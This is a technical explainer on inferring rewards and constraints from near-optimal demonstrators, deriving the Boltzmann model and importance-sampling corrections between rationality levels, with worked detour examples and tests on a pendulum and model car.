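# Importance-sampling corrections for near-optimal demonstrators when inferring rewards or constraints

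## The Boltzmann model of a demonstrator and the basics of importance sampling

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent was trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Roboticists reverse the problem because good behaviour is often easier to show than to score. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has only an expert's routes to learn from. If the robot copies the expert's turns, it can fail at junctions the expert never visited, but if it learns that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan its own route.

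Many methods for inferring rewards or constraints compare what the demonstrator did with everything else it could have done. This comparison is hard when the demonstrator is nearly optimal, because a simulated copy almost never does anything different. One remedy is to simulate a less careful demonstrator and reweight the results using importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating averages under one probability distribution from samples of another. This requires a probability model of the demonstrator, which most of the field borrows from statistical physics.

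### Unknown rewards and unknown constraints

A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. For a car, the states might be positions and speeds, and the actions might be steering and throttle commands. The return R(ξ) is the total reward collected along the trajectory.

In the classic form of the problem, the observer sees trajectories but does not know the reward. For example, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They assumed that the drivers were trading off time, safety, fuel and other costs, and tried to recover the weight the drivers put on each of 22 road features, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns.

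In other cases the observer already has a good idea of the reward and wants to know why the demonstrator doesn't collect more of it. The observer then looks for a constraint, which is a set of states or actions that the demonstrator must avoid. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driver who swerves out of the lane. Most drivers want to stay in their lane, so the swerve suggests that something is blocking the way. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses the example of a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. On a particular road the car never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit that the model lacks. Scobee and Sastry argue that hard prohibitions describe safety requirements, such as not hitting pedestrians,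 more naturally than penalties in the reward do.

Neither question has an answer without further assumptions. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Real demonstrators also make mistakes, so there may be no interesting reward under which their behaviour is exactly optimal. The observer needs a model that gives every trajectory some probability and gives better trajectories a higher probability.

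### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart and colleagues derived such a model from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the return is a weighted sum of features, θ·f(ξ), where f(ξ) counts the features along the trajectory and θ holds the unknown weights. The demonstrations supply the average feature counts. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce those averages, but most of them also favour some trajectories in ways the data do not support. The principle selects the distribution with the largest entropy, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), which is the most spread out of those that match the averages.

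The calculation is short. Maximise the entropy with a Lagrange multiplier θ for each feature average and one more, λ, to make the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero gives

−log P(ξ) − 1 + θ·f(ξ) + λ = 0,

so P(ξ) is proportional to exp(θ·f(ξ)). The multipliers that enforce the feature averages play the part of reward weights, and the exponent is the return. With a separate number β for how strongly the agent cares about return, the model becomes

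P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βR(ξ′)).

The sum runs over all allowed trajectories. In a continuous space, P becomes a density and the sum becomes an integral. With energy in place of negative return, this formula is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution from physics, and an agent that behaves this way is called a Boltzmann agent.

Z cancels when we take the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities, leaving P(ξ₁)/P(ξ₂) = exp(β(R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂))). Trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by e^β. This model compares whole trajectories, whereas other models assume that an agent weighs its options one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The trajectory model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-by-action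 model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the lone path gets half and the other two get a quarter each. On withheld taxi trips, the trajectory model's most likely route matched 78.79% of the distance driven, against 77.30% for the action-by-action model. The gap is small, but they report it as statistically significant.

The number β is the rationality level. At β = 0, the return has no effect and every allowed trajectory is equally probable. As β approaches infinity, the probability concentrates on the trajectory with the highest return, or is split evenly among several if they tie. Scobee and Sastry describe these extremes as a perfectly random agent and a perfect optimiser. They then drop β from their notation, which loses no generality because only the product βR enters the model, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A correction between two rationality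 levels has to include β explicitly because it changes β while holding R fixed.

The same fact makes a bare value of β hard to read. Stocking and colleagues used β = 0.67 for a simulated pendulum and β = 200 for a person steering a model car. The person was not some 300 times more rational than the pendulum's controller; the two rewards are on different scales. (They call β a temperature parameter. In the physics convention it is an inverse temperature, so high β means cold, orderly behaviour.)

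A constraint changes the model in a simple way. Under constraint c, any trajectory that breaks c has probability zero, and the rest keep their relative odds:

Pc(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Zc if ξ obeys c, and 0 otherwise.

Here Zc is the same sum as before, but over only the trajectories that obey c, and Z0 is the sum with no constraint. If c rules out any trajectory, Zc is smaller than Z0, and each remaining trajectory becomes more probable by the factor Z0/Zc. Stocking and colleagues prove that the inverse ratio, Zc/Z0, is the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would obey c by chance.

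All of this assumes that each action has only one possible result. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the exponential form for deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state. Random dynamics require a different model.

### The partition function and its derivatives

Z bears the name partition function, again from physics. It looks like mere bookkeeping, a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As a function of β, though, it holds a good deal of information about the agent. Differentiate log Z once:

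d log Z / dβ = (1/Z) Σ R(ξ) exp(βR(ξ)) = Σ R(ξ) P(ξ).

The right-hand side is the mean return of a Boltzmann agent at level β. Differentiate again, using the quotient rule on Z′/Z:

d² log Z / dβ² = Z″/Z − (Z′/Z)² = mean of R² − (mean of R)².

That is the variance of the return. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, state both identities for Gibbs distributions in general. Their energy H is −R here, so their identity for the mean has a minus sign.

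The mean return changes with β at a rate equal to the variance of the return. Variance is never negative, so the mean return never falls as β rises. A small increase in β improves the agent a lot when returns vary widely across trajectories, but very little near the optimum, where little variance remains. The two derivatives also determine how far apart two rationality levels are for the purposes of sampling, which is the starting point for the theory of how many samples a correction needs.

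Z is difficult to compute because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. For finite problems, Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing trajectories by working backwards from the end of the task and adding up exponentiated rewards state by state. Their road network had more than 300,000 states. Continuous states don't fit in a finite table, so the practical approach is to simulate trajectories and average over them. The useful trajectories may not be the ones that the demonstrator model produces.

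### Importance sampling

Take any quantity f(ξ), such as the return, or an indicator that equals 1 when a trajectory obeys a constraint and 0 when it does not. The goal is its average under a distribution p, the target. Samples from p are expensive or uninformative, but samples from another distribution q, the proposal, are easy to get. Importance sampling rests on multiplying and dividing by q:

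Σ f(ξ) p(ξ) = Σ f(ξ) [p(ξ)/q(ξ)] q(ξ).

The left side is the average of f under the target. The right side is the average under the proposal of f times the importance weight, w(ξ) = p(ξ)/q(ξ). If the proposal produces a trajectory twice as often as the target would, that trajectory counts half. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) contrasts this with rejection sampling, which discards some draws so that the rest follow the target. Importance sampling keeps every draw and weights it. If the proposal equals the target, all the weights are equal and the result is an ordinary average.

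Dividing by q is valid only where q is positive, so the proposal must give positive probability to every trajectory that has positive probability under the target. This is called the support condition. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that if the proposal misses a region, no weight can restore that region's contribution, because there are no samples there to weight.

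The condition is easy to check for Boltzmann agents. An exponential is never zero, so every allowed trajectory has positive probability at any finite β, and two levels with the same allowed trajectories always cover each other. If only one of them is constrained, coverage holds in one direction. Samples from an unconstrained agent can be reweighted to a constrained target by giving zero weight to trajectories that break the constraint, but samples from a constrained agent can't be reweighted to an unconstrained target because they never include those trajectories.

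Given n draws ξ₁, …, ξₙ from the proposal, the plain estimate is

(1/n) Σ w(ξᵢ) f(ξᵢ).

Under the support condition it is unbiased: averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure, it equals the true value, as *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) sets out. But it requires the weights exactly, including the normalising constants of both distributions. For a target at demonstrator level βd and a proposal at sampler level βs, the weight is

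w(ξ) = (Zs/Zd) exp((βd − βs)R(ξ)),

where Zs and Zd are the partition functions at the two levels. The exponential takes one line of code once the return is known. The ratio in front is usually out of reach.

The self-normalised estimate gets around this. It uses the weights without their constant, v(ξ) = exp((βd − βs)R(ξ)), and divides by their sum:

Σ v(ξᵢ) f(ξᵢ) / Σ v(ξᵢ).

Any constant factor in the weights appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Gleave and Toyer derive this form by noting that the missing constant is an average under the proposal, so the same draws can estimate it. Here the mean of v under the sampler is Zd/Zs, so the denominator can also be used to estimate this ratio of partition functions.

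Cancelling the constant introduces some bias, because the estimate is a ratio of two random sums and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The bias can be large with few draws, but it shrinks as n grows, and the estimate converges to the right value.

Suppose, for example, that there are only three trajectories, with returns 0, −1 and −2. If βd = log 10 ≈ 2.30, each unit of lost return makes a trajectory a tenth as probable for the demonstrator. If βs = log 2 ≈ 0.69, it makes the trajectory half as probable for the sampler. The partition functions are then Zd = 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 and Zs = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75.

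| Return | Target probability | Proposal probability | Weight without constant, v | Exact weight, w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.901 | 0.571 | 1 | 1.577 |
| −1 | 0.090 | 0.286 | 0.2 | 0.315 |
| −2 | 0.009 | 0.143 | 0.04 | 0.063 |

The demonstrator's true mean return is −0.12/1.11 ≈ −0.108, and the sampler's is −0.571. Suppose seven draws from the sampler fall in exact proportion to its probabilities, so four have return 0, two have −1 and one has −2. The weights v sum to 4 + 0.4 + 0.04 = 4.44, and the weighted returns sum to −0.4 − 0.08 = −0.48. The self-normalised estimate is therefore −0.48/4.44 ≈ −0.108, and both it and the plain estimate equal the true mean. The mean of v is 4.44/7 ≈ 0.634, which equals the ratio of the partition functions, 1.11/1.75.

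Real draws rarely come out so neatly. Counts of five, one and one give a plain estimate of −0.063 and a self-normalised estimate of −0.053. Counts of three, three and one give −0.153 and −0.187.

The bias is clearest with a single draw. The weight cancels, so the self-normalised estimate is just the return of that draw, and its average over repetitions is the sampler's uncorrected mean, −0.571. With two draws, the average is −0.285. The plain estimate averages −0.108 at any sample size, though individual values can be far off with only one or two draws.

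### The detour example

Three trajectories are too few to show how the correction behaves as tasks get longer. A slightly larger model shows this and can still be solved exactly.

An agent makes T decisions in a row. At each it either goes direct, for a reward of 0, or takes a detour, for a reward of −1. There are 2^T trajectories, and the return of each is minus its number of detours. Every decision contributes a factor of 1 or e^−β to exp(βR), independently of the others, so the sum over trajectories factorises:

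Z0 = (1 + e^−β)^T.

A Boltzmann agent in this world decides each step separately and takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + e^β), which is 1/2 at β = 0. The derivatives of log Z0 give a mean return of −T/(1 + e^β) and a variance of T e^β/(1 + e^β)². These are the mean and variance of a count of independent events, with the sign of the mean reversed. Chatterjee and Diaconis analyze the same structure as a row of magnetic spins that each point up or down independently.

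Now let a constraint forbid the direct choice at one particular decision, as if a road were closed there. Every allowed trajectory takes the detour at that point, which contributes a factor of e^−β, and the other T − 1 decisions are as free as before. So Zc = e^−β (1 + e^−β)^(T−1), and

Zc/Z0 = e^−β / (1 + e^−β) = 1/(1 + e^β).

The length of the task has dropped out. The ratio is the probability that an unconstrained agent would take that one detour anyway.

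For ten decisions and β = 5, Z0 = (1.00674)^10 ≈ 1.069. The perfect trajectory, direct at every step, has probability 1/1.069, or about 94%. The mean return is −0.067. The constraint ratio is 1/(1 + e^5) ≈ 0.0067, so an observer who simulates this agent without the constraint needs about 149 trajectories, on average, to get one that obeys it.

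## Ranking possible constraints when the demonstrator is nearly optimal

An observer who knows the reward can use the ratio Zc/Z0 to choose from a list of candidate constraints, picking the one under which the demonstrations would have been most probable. Scobee and Sastry named this method maximum-likelihood constraint inference. The rule holds at any rationality level, but the simplest way of estimating the ratio by simulation fails when the demonstrator is nearly optimal.

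### The likeliest constraint has the smallest partition function

Suppose the observer has N independent demonstrations, ξ₁ to ξN. Their joint probability under candidate c is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(ξ₁, …, ξN | c) = exp(β(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξN))) / Zc^N if every demonstration obeys c, and 0 otherwise.

The numerator is the same for every candidate because the demonstrations' returns don't depend on c. Any candidate that a demonstration violates has probability zero. The others differ only in Zc, so the one with the smallest Zc has the highest likelihood. By Bayes' rule, it is also the most probable if the observer considered all candidates equally plausible beforehand.

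The rule makes sense because a smaller Zc means that the probability of each remaining trajectory, including the demonstrator's, is multiplied by a larger factor, Z0/Zc. Equivalently, among the constraints the demonstrator never broke, the rule picks the one that an unconstrained agent would break most often.

The list of candidates needs to be chosen carefully, because if it contained every possible set of states and actions, the top-ranked constraint would always be the one that forbids everything outside the demonstrations. Large regions also tend to rank above small ones, whether or not they are real constraints, because they block more trajectories. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, therefore recommend candidates of equal size.

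Scobee and Sastry start with small candidate constraints, each forbidding a single state, action or feature. They add the most likely candidate, recalculate, and repeat until the next one would barely improve the fit, measured by the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model. This is the average, over the demonstrations, of the log ratio between a trajectory's frequency in the data and its probability under the model. Adding a constraint changes neither the frequencies nor the returns, so the divergence falls by exactly log(Zold/Znew), where Zold and Znew are the partition functions before and after the addition. With their preferred threshold of 0.1, they accept a new constraint only if an agent under the constraints found so far would break it on more than about 9.5% of its trajectories, since e^−0.1 ≈ 0.905.

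The method recovered a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states from 100 simulated demonstrations in a 9-by-9 grid. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, but agents would almost never have made that move anyway because the goal was in the bottom-right corner. In a test using recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the method found the obstacle, along with three cells that were not part of it.

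The rule itself can miss constraints away from the demonstrator's route. *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety* (McPherson, 2022) gives an example in another grid world, where a cell on the straight line to the goal had a ratio of 0.29. Constraints added after the fourth did much less to explain the demonstrations. When the ratio reached 0.96, the method picked a false constraint, with three true ones in the upper half of the grid still undetected. Those three hardly changed the agent's behaviour, which therefore gave hardly any evidence of them. Scobee and Sastry's threshold would have rejected the false constraint. Lowering the threshold can recover missed constraints, but they warn that it can also add more false ones.

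*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) extended the rule to a mixture of demonstrators with different preferences, but the rule still had the same weakness. From 20 demonstrations on a 6-by-6 grid, the method recovered the forbidden water tiles but also marked as forbidden several harmless tiles that no demonstrator had visited.

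### Estimating the ratio by simulation

On a small grid, a computer can calculate every Zc exactly. Continuous states require sampling, and Stocking and colleagues base theirs on the fact that Zc/Z0 is the probability that an unconstrained trajectory obeys c. They call this Theorem 1, and the proof takes one line. Zc is the sum of exp(βR(ξ)) over the trajectories that obey c, so dividing by Z0 turns each term into a probability under the unconstrained model:

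Zc/Z0 = Σ exp(βR(ξ))/Z0 = Σ P0(ξ), summing over the trajectories that obey c.

The observer can therefore simulate n trajectories without any constraint and count the share that obey each candidate. One batch serves the whole list, since checking another candidate requires no new simulation. That helps when lists are long. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, considered 2,665 possible limits on the directions in which a robot could push. (They scored the candidates action by action, using the behaviour of the robot and its partner, and not by comparing values of Zc.)

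The simulation can also run in advance, because it doesn't use the demonstrations. When a demonstration arrives, the observer removes the candidate constraints it violates and finds the smallest ratio among the rest. Stocking and colleagues wanted this speed for robots that must react as soon as another driver swerves.

To simulate a Boltzmann agent in a continuous space, they trained a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The training minimises the KL divergence from the policy's trajectories to the Boltzmann distribution, which is the mean of log π(ξ) − βR(ξ) + log Z0 under the policy π. The unknown log Z0 is constant, so the training can instead maximise the mean of R(ξ) − (1/β) log π(ξ), the return plus a bonus for unpredictability. They also divided the controls into a few discrete levels, because policies for continuous controls usually sample from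 a bell curve around one action. Such a policy would settle on a single route where a Boltzmann agent would use several.

Theorem 1 holds only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random dynamics, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, keep the smallest-ratio rule but calculate the ratio backwards from the end of the task. At each step, they average the logarithm of the next step's ratio over the random outcomes. The resulting ratio can be smaller than the share of trajectories that obey the constraint, in which case counting those trajectories would overestimate the ratio.

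### Why counting fails at high rationality

Stocking and colleagues note that counting works badly for a highly optimal demonstrator. At high β, the simulated trajectories cluster around the best route, and very few have the lower returns that a constraint would force on the agent.

Suppose that c blocks the best route and that the best trajectory obeying c earns Δ less. The best trajectories dominate both partition functions at high β, so

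Zc/Z0 ≈ k exp(−βΔ),

where k is the number of trajectories tied for best under c, divided by the number tied for best overall. The ratio shrinks exponentially as β rises. If c lies away from the best route, almost every simulated trajectory obeys it, and the ratio is close to 1. Only a candidate that blocks some of several equally good routes gets a ratio in between.

The detour example shows both extremes. With ten decisions and β = 8, an agent takes any particular detour with probability 1/(1 + e^8) ≈ 0.000335. The table gives the results for four candidate constraints, judged using 1,000 simulated trajectories.

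| Candidate constraint | True ratio Zc/Z0 | Chance that the estimate is exactly 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route closed at one decision | 0.000335 | 72% (estimate 0) |
| Direct route closed at two decisions | 0.00000011 | over 99.9% (estimate 0) |
| Detour closed at one decision | 0.99966 | 72% (estimate 1) |
| Detour closed at two decisions | 0.99933 | 51% (estimate 1) |

The true ratios in the top two rows differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, so rough estimates would be enough to rank them. But the simulation will usually give 0 for both. If one of the 1,000 trajectories obeys the first candidate, that candidate's estimate will be 0.001, three times the true value. Candidates with an estimate of 0 tie for first place because the rule selects the smallest ratio. The observer would learn that all the tied candidates block the usual route, but not which one best explains the demonstration.

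Stocking and colleagues support the counting method with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the share in n samples differs from the true probability by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). For 1,000 samples and an error of 0.05, the bound is about 1.3%. This guarantee is good for ratios of 0.2 and 0.6, but not for ratios of 0.000335 and 0.00000011, because an estimate of 0 is within 0.05 of both. Using the inequality to guarantee an error below a tenth of 0.000335 with 95% confidence takes about 1.6 billion trajectories.

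Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic here because it ignores how small the variance of a rare event is. Relative error, the standard deviation of an estimate divided by the true value, is a more useful measure. Lam and Meesena (2026) use it in *Safe Start* to explain why simple counting fails for rare disasters such as extreme financial losses. For an event with probability p, the relative error of a single draw is √((1 − p)/p), and averaging n draws divides it by √n. In the detour example, (1 − p)/p is exactly e^β, so the relative error is √(e^β/n). With β = 8 and n = 1,000, it is 173%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 298,000 trajectories, and each further unit of β would multiply that number by e.

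### Correcting from a lower rationality level

Stocking and colleagues suggest sampling trajectories at a rationality level βs below the demonstrator's level βd. The less rational agent takes more detours, so many more of its trajectories satisfy candidate constraints that block the best route. Ratios estimated from these samples describe that agent rather than the demonstrator, and Theorem 2 in their paper corrects for the difference.

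Start with the partition function for the demonstrator under c, and split each exponential in two:

Zd,c = Σ exp(βdR(ξ)) = Σ exp((βd − βs)R(ξ)) exp(βsR(ξ)), summing over the trajectories that obey c.

Now divide by Zs,c. The last factor becomes exp(βsR(ξ))/Zs,c, which is the probability of ξ for the sampler under c. The sum is therefore an average over the constrained sampler's trajectories:

Zd,c/Zs,c = Es,c[exp((βd − βs)R(ξ))].

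That is Theorem 2. To draw from the constrained sampler, it is enough to simulate the unconstrained one and discard every trajectory that breaks c. Theorem 1, applied at level βs, gives Zs,c/Zs,0 as the share that remain. Multiplying the two ratios cancels Zs,c and leaves a single average over the unconstrained sampler:

Zd,c/Zs,0 = Es,0[1c(ξ) exp((βd − βs)R(ξ))],

where 1c(ξ) is 1 if ξ obeys c and 0 if it doesn't.

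The two routes agree both in theory and on any actual batch. If m of n trajectories obey c, the mean weight of those m, multiplied by m/n, equals the sum of their weights divided by n, which is the single average. The observer can therefore skip the intermediate ratios and add up the weights.

The plain average is an unbiased estimate of Zd,c/Zs,0. The denominator Zs,0 is unknown but the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the smallest ratio also has the smallest Zd,c. To estimate the demonstrator's actual ratio, Zd,c/Zd,0, an observer can divide the plain average by the mean weight of the whole batch, which estimates Zd,0/Zs,0. This gives a self-normalised estimate and leaves the ranking unchanged.

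Physicists have long used the same identity. *The dawn of alchemical free-energy methods in biomolecular simulations* (2025) traces it to Robert Zwanzig, who showed in 1954 how to calculate the free-energy difference between two states from samples of one of them. Free energy is proportional to −log Z, so a difference in free energy corresponds to a ratio of partition functions. Chemists use the method to calculate how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, as *A Partition Function Estimator* (2024) describes.

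### The procedure

The observer needs the reward, a value for βd, a list of candidates and a simulator.

1. Choose βs below βd and obtain an unconstrained sampler at that level. A lower βs produces more detours but makes the weights more uneven.
2. Simulate n trajectories. For each one, record its return and which candidates it obeys.
3. Give trajectory i the log weight ℓi = (βd − βs)R(ξi).
4. For each candidate c, calculate Lc = log(Σ exp(ℓi)) − log n, where the sum covers only the trajectories that obey c. This estimates log(Zd,c/Zs,0).
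5. Strike out every candidate that a demonstration breaks.
6. Choose the remaining candidate with the smallest Lc.

A computer can't safely carry out step 4 as written. If βd − βs = 6 and a trajectory has a return of −150, its weight is e^−900, which is too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic and turns into 0. If this happens to every trajectory that obeys c, the logarithm is minus infinity. The solution is to find the largest log weight M in the sum and use

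log Σ exp(ℓi) = M + log Σ exp(ℓi − M).

The largest term is now exactly 1. Some of the others may still round to 0, but only when they are negligible beside it, as *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) explains. The same source notes that the result always lies between M and M + log n. When βd − βs is large, Lc therefore depends mostly on the best return among the sampled trajectories that obey c. (An optimiser can also look for that trajectory directly.)

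If no sampled trajectory obeys a candidate, Lc is minus infinity however it is computed, and the candidate goes to the top of the ranking. The observer should treat that value as missing and either lower βs or draw more trajectories.

For candidates away from the best route, it is better to add up the weights of the trajectories that break c. The total weight of all trajectories, whether they obey c or break it, is the same for every candidate, so ranking by the largest sum for trajectories that break c gives the same order as ranking by the smallest Zc. Using this sum avoids comparing numbers that differ only in the fourth decimal place.

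### The detour example with ten decisions

Suppose one candidate constraint closes the direct route at one of the ten decisions, with βd = 8, βs = 2 and n = 1,000. A sampler at βs = 2 takes any given detour with probability 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.119, so about 119 of its trajectories obey the constraint. Each trajectory has weight exp(6R), which is a factor of e^−6 for each detour. The average weight over the whole batch, counting trajectories that violate the constraint as 0, has an expected value of 0.0000946. Without the constraint, the mean weight has an expected value of 0.282. The ratio of the two is 0.000335, which is the correct value.

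The relative error of the average weight is √((ρ − 1)/n), where n is the number of samples and ρ, the relative second moment, is the mean squared weight divided by the squared mean weight. In this example, both means are ratios of partition functions because the weight exp(6R) and its square exp(12R) are both exponential in R. This gives ρ ≈ 26.1 and a relative error of about 16%.

| | Counting at β = 8 | Correcting from βs = 2 |
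|---|---|---|
| Trajectories expected to obey c, out of 1,000 | 0.34 | 119 |
| Chance that none obeys c | 72% | negligible |
| Relative error with 1,000 trajectories | 173% | 16% |
| Trajectories needed for a relative error of 10% | 298,000 | 2,500 |

Only about 38 of the 1,000 trajectories take the forced detour and go direct everywhere else, but they supply 99.7% of the expected total. The other trajectories among the 119 take at least one more detour, which divides their weight by at least e^6 ≈ 403. The correction is therefore close to counting 38 useful trajectories, which gives a relative error of about 1/√38, or 16%. Each additional free decision multiplies ρ by about 1.13, so the advantage shrinks as tasks get longer.

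The error in the demonstrator's own ratio, Zd,c/Zd,0, is slightly larger, about 17%, because the denominator is also an estimate. Both errors are easily small enough to separate candidates whose ratios differ by a factor of 3,000, although the candidate that closes two direct routes is harder to measure.

### What goes wrong without the correction

An observer might sample at a low βs to get a useful number of detours and then rank the candidates by the sampler's own ratios. In the detour example, the ranking would stay the same, since closing two direct routes still gives a smaller ratio at βs = 2 (0.014) than closing one (0.119).

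In other cases the order reverses. Suppose the best route has a return of 0 and passes through two places, A and B. One alternative with a return of −1 avoids A but not B. Twenty alternatives with a return of −2 avoid B but not A. The demonstrator takes the only route that avoids both, with a return of −3. The partition functions for the two candidates are

ZA = e^−β + e^−3β and ZB = 20e^−2β + e^−3β.

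At βs = 2 the two values are 0.138 and 0.369, so a closure at A looks more likely. At βd = 8 they are 0.000335 and 0.00000225, and a closure at B is more likely by a factor of about 149. A nearly optimal demonstrator that only had to avoid A would have taken the better alternative. The less rational sampler ranks A first because it gives too much weight to the number of alternatives and too little to how good they are.

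Even when the order is right, the observer's confidence can be badly wrong. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on discretised dynamics, propose using Bayes' rule to judge whether the likeliest constraint is present at all. If the prior probability is π and N demonstrations all obey the constraint, the probability that it is real becomes

π / (π + (1 − π)(Zc/Z0)^N).

If the constraint in the detour example has a prior probability of 1%, one demonstration that obeys it raises that probability to 97% with the demonstrator's ratio of 0.000335, but to only 8% with the sampler's ratio of 0.119.

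For candidates away from the best route, the error is in the opposite direction. A closed detour at one decision has a ratio of 0.9997 for the demonstrator but 0.881 for the sampler. Scobee and Sastry's threshold accepts any candidate with a ratio below 0.905, so an observer who used the sampler's ratio would conclude that the detour was closed, when the demonstrator had only preferred the direct route.

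### Tests on a pendulum and a model car

Stocking and colleagues tested their continuous method on a simulated pendulum and a real model car. The pendulum had to reach a goal state within five seconds while using little torque and avoiding a forbidden combination of angle and angular velocity. They divided the range of angles and velocities into a 10-by-10 grid, which gave 100 candidate constraints. They used two of these as true constraints in separate experiments, each with 65 demonstrations. In their 2021 paper on discretised dynamics, they obtained a sample of this size by starting with 100 random pairs of start and goal states and removing those for which the pendulum could not reach the goal in time.

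An optimal-control program generated the demonstrations, though it could get stuck in locally optimal solutions. For each goal, Stocking and colleagues trained a separate policy at β = 0.67, the value that best fitted the demonstrations, and simulated it 10,000 times from the demonstrator's starting state. In each of 200 trials, they then picked demonstrations at random and recorded the true constraint's rank. After a few demonstrations, the true constraint was among the most likely candidates in both experiments. Their earlier method, which approximates the pendulum's motion on a grid, did about as well for the constraint near the pendulum's stable resting position. The new method did better for the other constraint, which is in a region where the motion is unstable and small approximation errors grow.

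In the car experiment, a person steered a one-tenth-scale model by remote control along a track, trying to stay in the right lane and reach the end quickly. An obstacle blocked part of the lane. The candidate constraints were 28 regions of road, 14 in each lane. Stocking and colleagues chose the reward and β = 200 so that a trained policy would match the person's driving when there was no obstacle. They simulated 1,000 trajectories and discarded those that left the track or missed the goal, which amounts to treating staying on the track and reaching the goal as known constraints.

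They collected seven demonstrations and made a separate inference from each. Three led to the region that most closely matched the obstacle. The other four led to a neighbouring region, because the driver had turned slightly earlier than necessary and so avoided that region too.

Neither experiment tests Theorem 2, because the rankings use uncorrected ratios. For the pendulum, Stocking and colleagues ranked the candidate constraints by how often the sampled trajectories broke them. For the car, they used estimates of Zs,c/Zs,0, the ratio at the sampler's own level. They give only one value of β for each experiment. Either the sampler was at the demonstrator's level and no correction was needed, or it was at a lower level and they left the correction out. The results are evidence that a learned sampler and simple counting can find a constraint, but the support for Theorem 2 comes from its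 proof.

The sample sizes also limit how finely the counts could separate the candidates. With 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality keeps the errors for all 100 pendulum candidates at once below about 0.02 for one batch of 10,000 trajectories. For the car's 28 candidates, the bound is about 0.06 at best, because some of the 1,000 trajectories were unusable. That is enough to separate regions on the driver's usual line from regions in the other lane, but not to guarantee the order of two neighbouring regions that both block the usual line. This last comparison decided four of the seven demonstrations if the neighbour lay just before the obstacle, as the early turns suggest.

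## Correcting the gradient when a reward or constraint function is learned

Ranking works when the observer can list every candidate in advance. A reward with 22 weights, or a neural network with thousands, has too many possible settings to list, so the observer starts from a guess and changes it in small steps that make the demonstrations more probable. Each step requires an average over the trajectories that the current model would produce. The observer can estimate this average with weighted samples from another distribution, but the target distribution changes whenever the reward does.

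### The gradient of the log-likelihood

Let Rθ(ξ) be the return under a reward with adjustable parameters θ. The usual convention sets β = 1, so that Rθ absorbs the demonstrator's rationality level. The average log-probability of N demonstrations is then

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ Rθ(ξᵢ) − log Zθ.

The first term rises when the demonstrations earn more reward. The second penalises rewards that are generous to everything. Its gradient follows from the same calculation that gave the mean return as the derivative of log Z:

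∇log Zθ = (1/Zθ) Σ ∇Rθ(ξ) exp(Rθ(ξ)) = Eθ[∇Rθ(ξ)],

where Eθ is the average over the current model's trajectories. Therefore

∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ∇Rθ(ξᵢ) − Eθ[∇Rθ(ξ)].

If the return is a weighted sum of features, θ·f(ξ), then ∇Rθ(ξ) is f(ξ), and the gradient is the average features of the demonstrations minus the expected features under the model. If a driver makes fewer hard turns than the model predicts, the update lowers the weight on hard turns. The updates stop when the two averages agree, which is the condition from which the maximum-entropy model was derived.

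For a linear reward, the second derivative of L is minus the covariance matrix of the features. L is therefore concave, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, as it can when the reward is a neural network.

### Estimating the model's average from weighted samples

The demonstrations supply the first average directly. The second is expensive, because sampling from the current model means training a new policy after every change to θ. Importance sampling avoids this. Given M trajectories from a proposal q, the self-normalised estimate is

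Eθ[∇Rθ(ξ)] ≈ Σ v(ξⱼ) ∇Rθ(ξⱼ) / Σ v(ξⱼ), with v(ξ) = exp(Rθ(ξ))/q(ξ).

The numerator of v is larger for trajectories with higher return under the current reward, and the denominator corrects for the sampler's preferences. If the sampler is a Boltzmann agent with the same reward but a lower rationality level, v reduces to exp((βd − βs)R(ξ)), up to a constant. When θ changes, the observer can keep the same trajectories and recompute only their returns.

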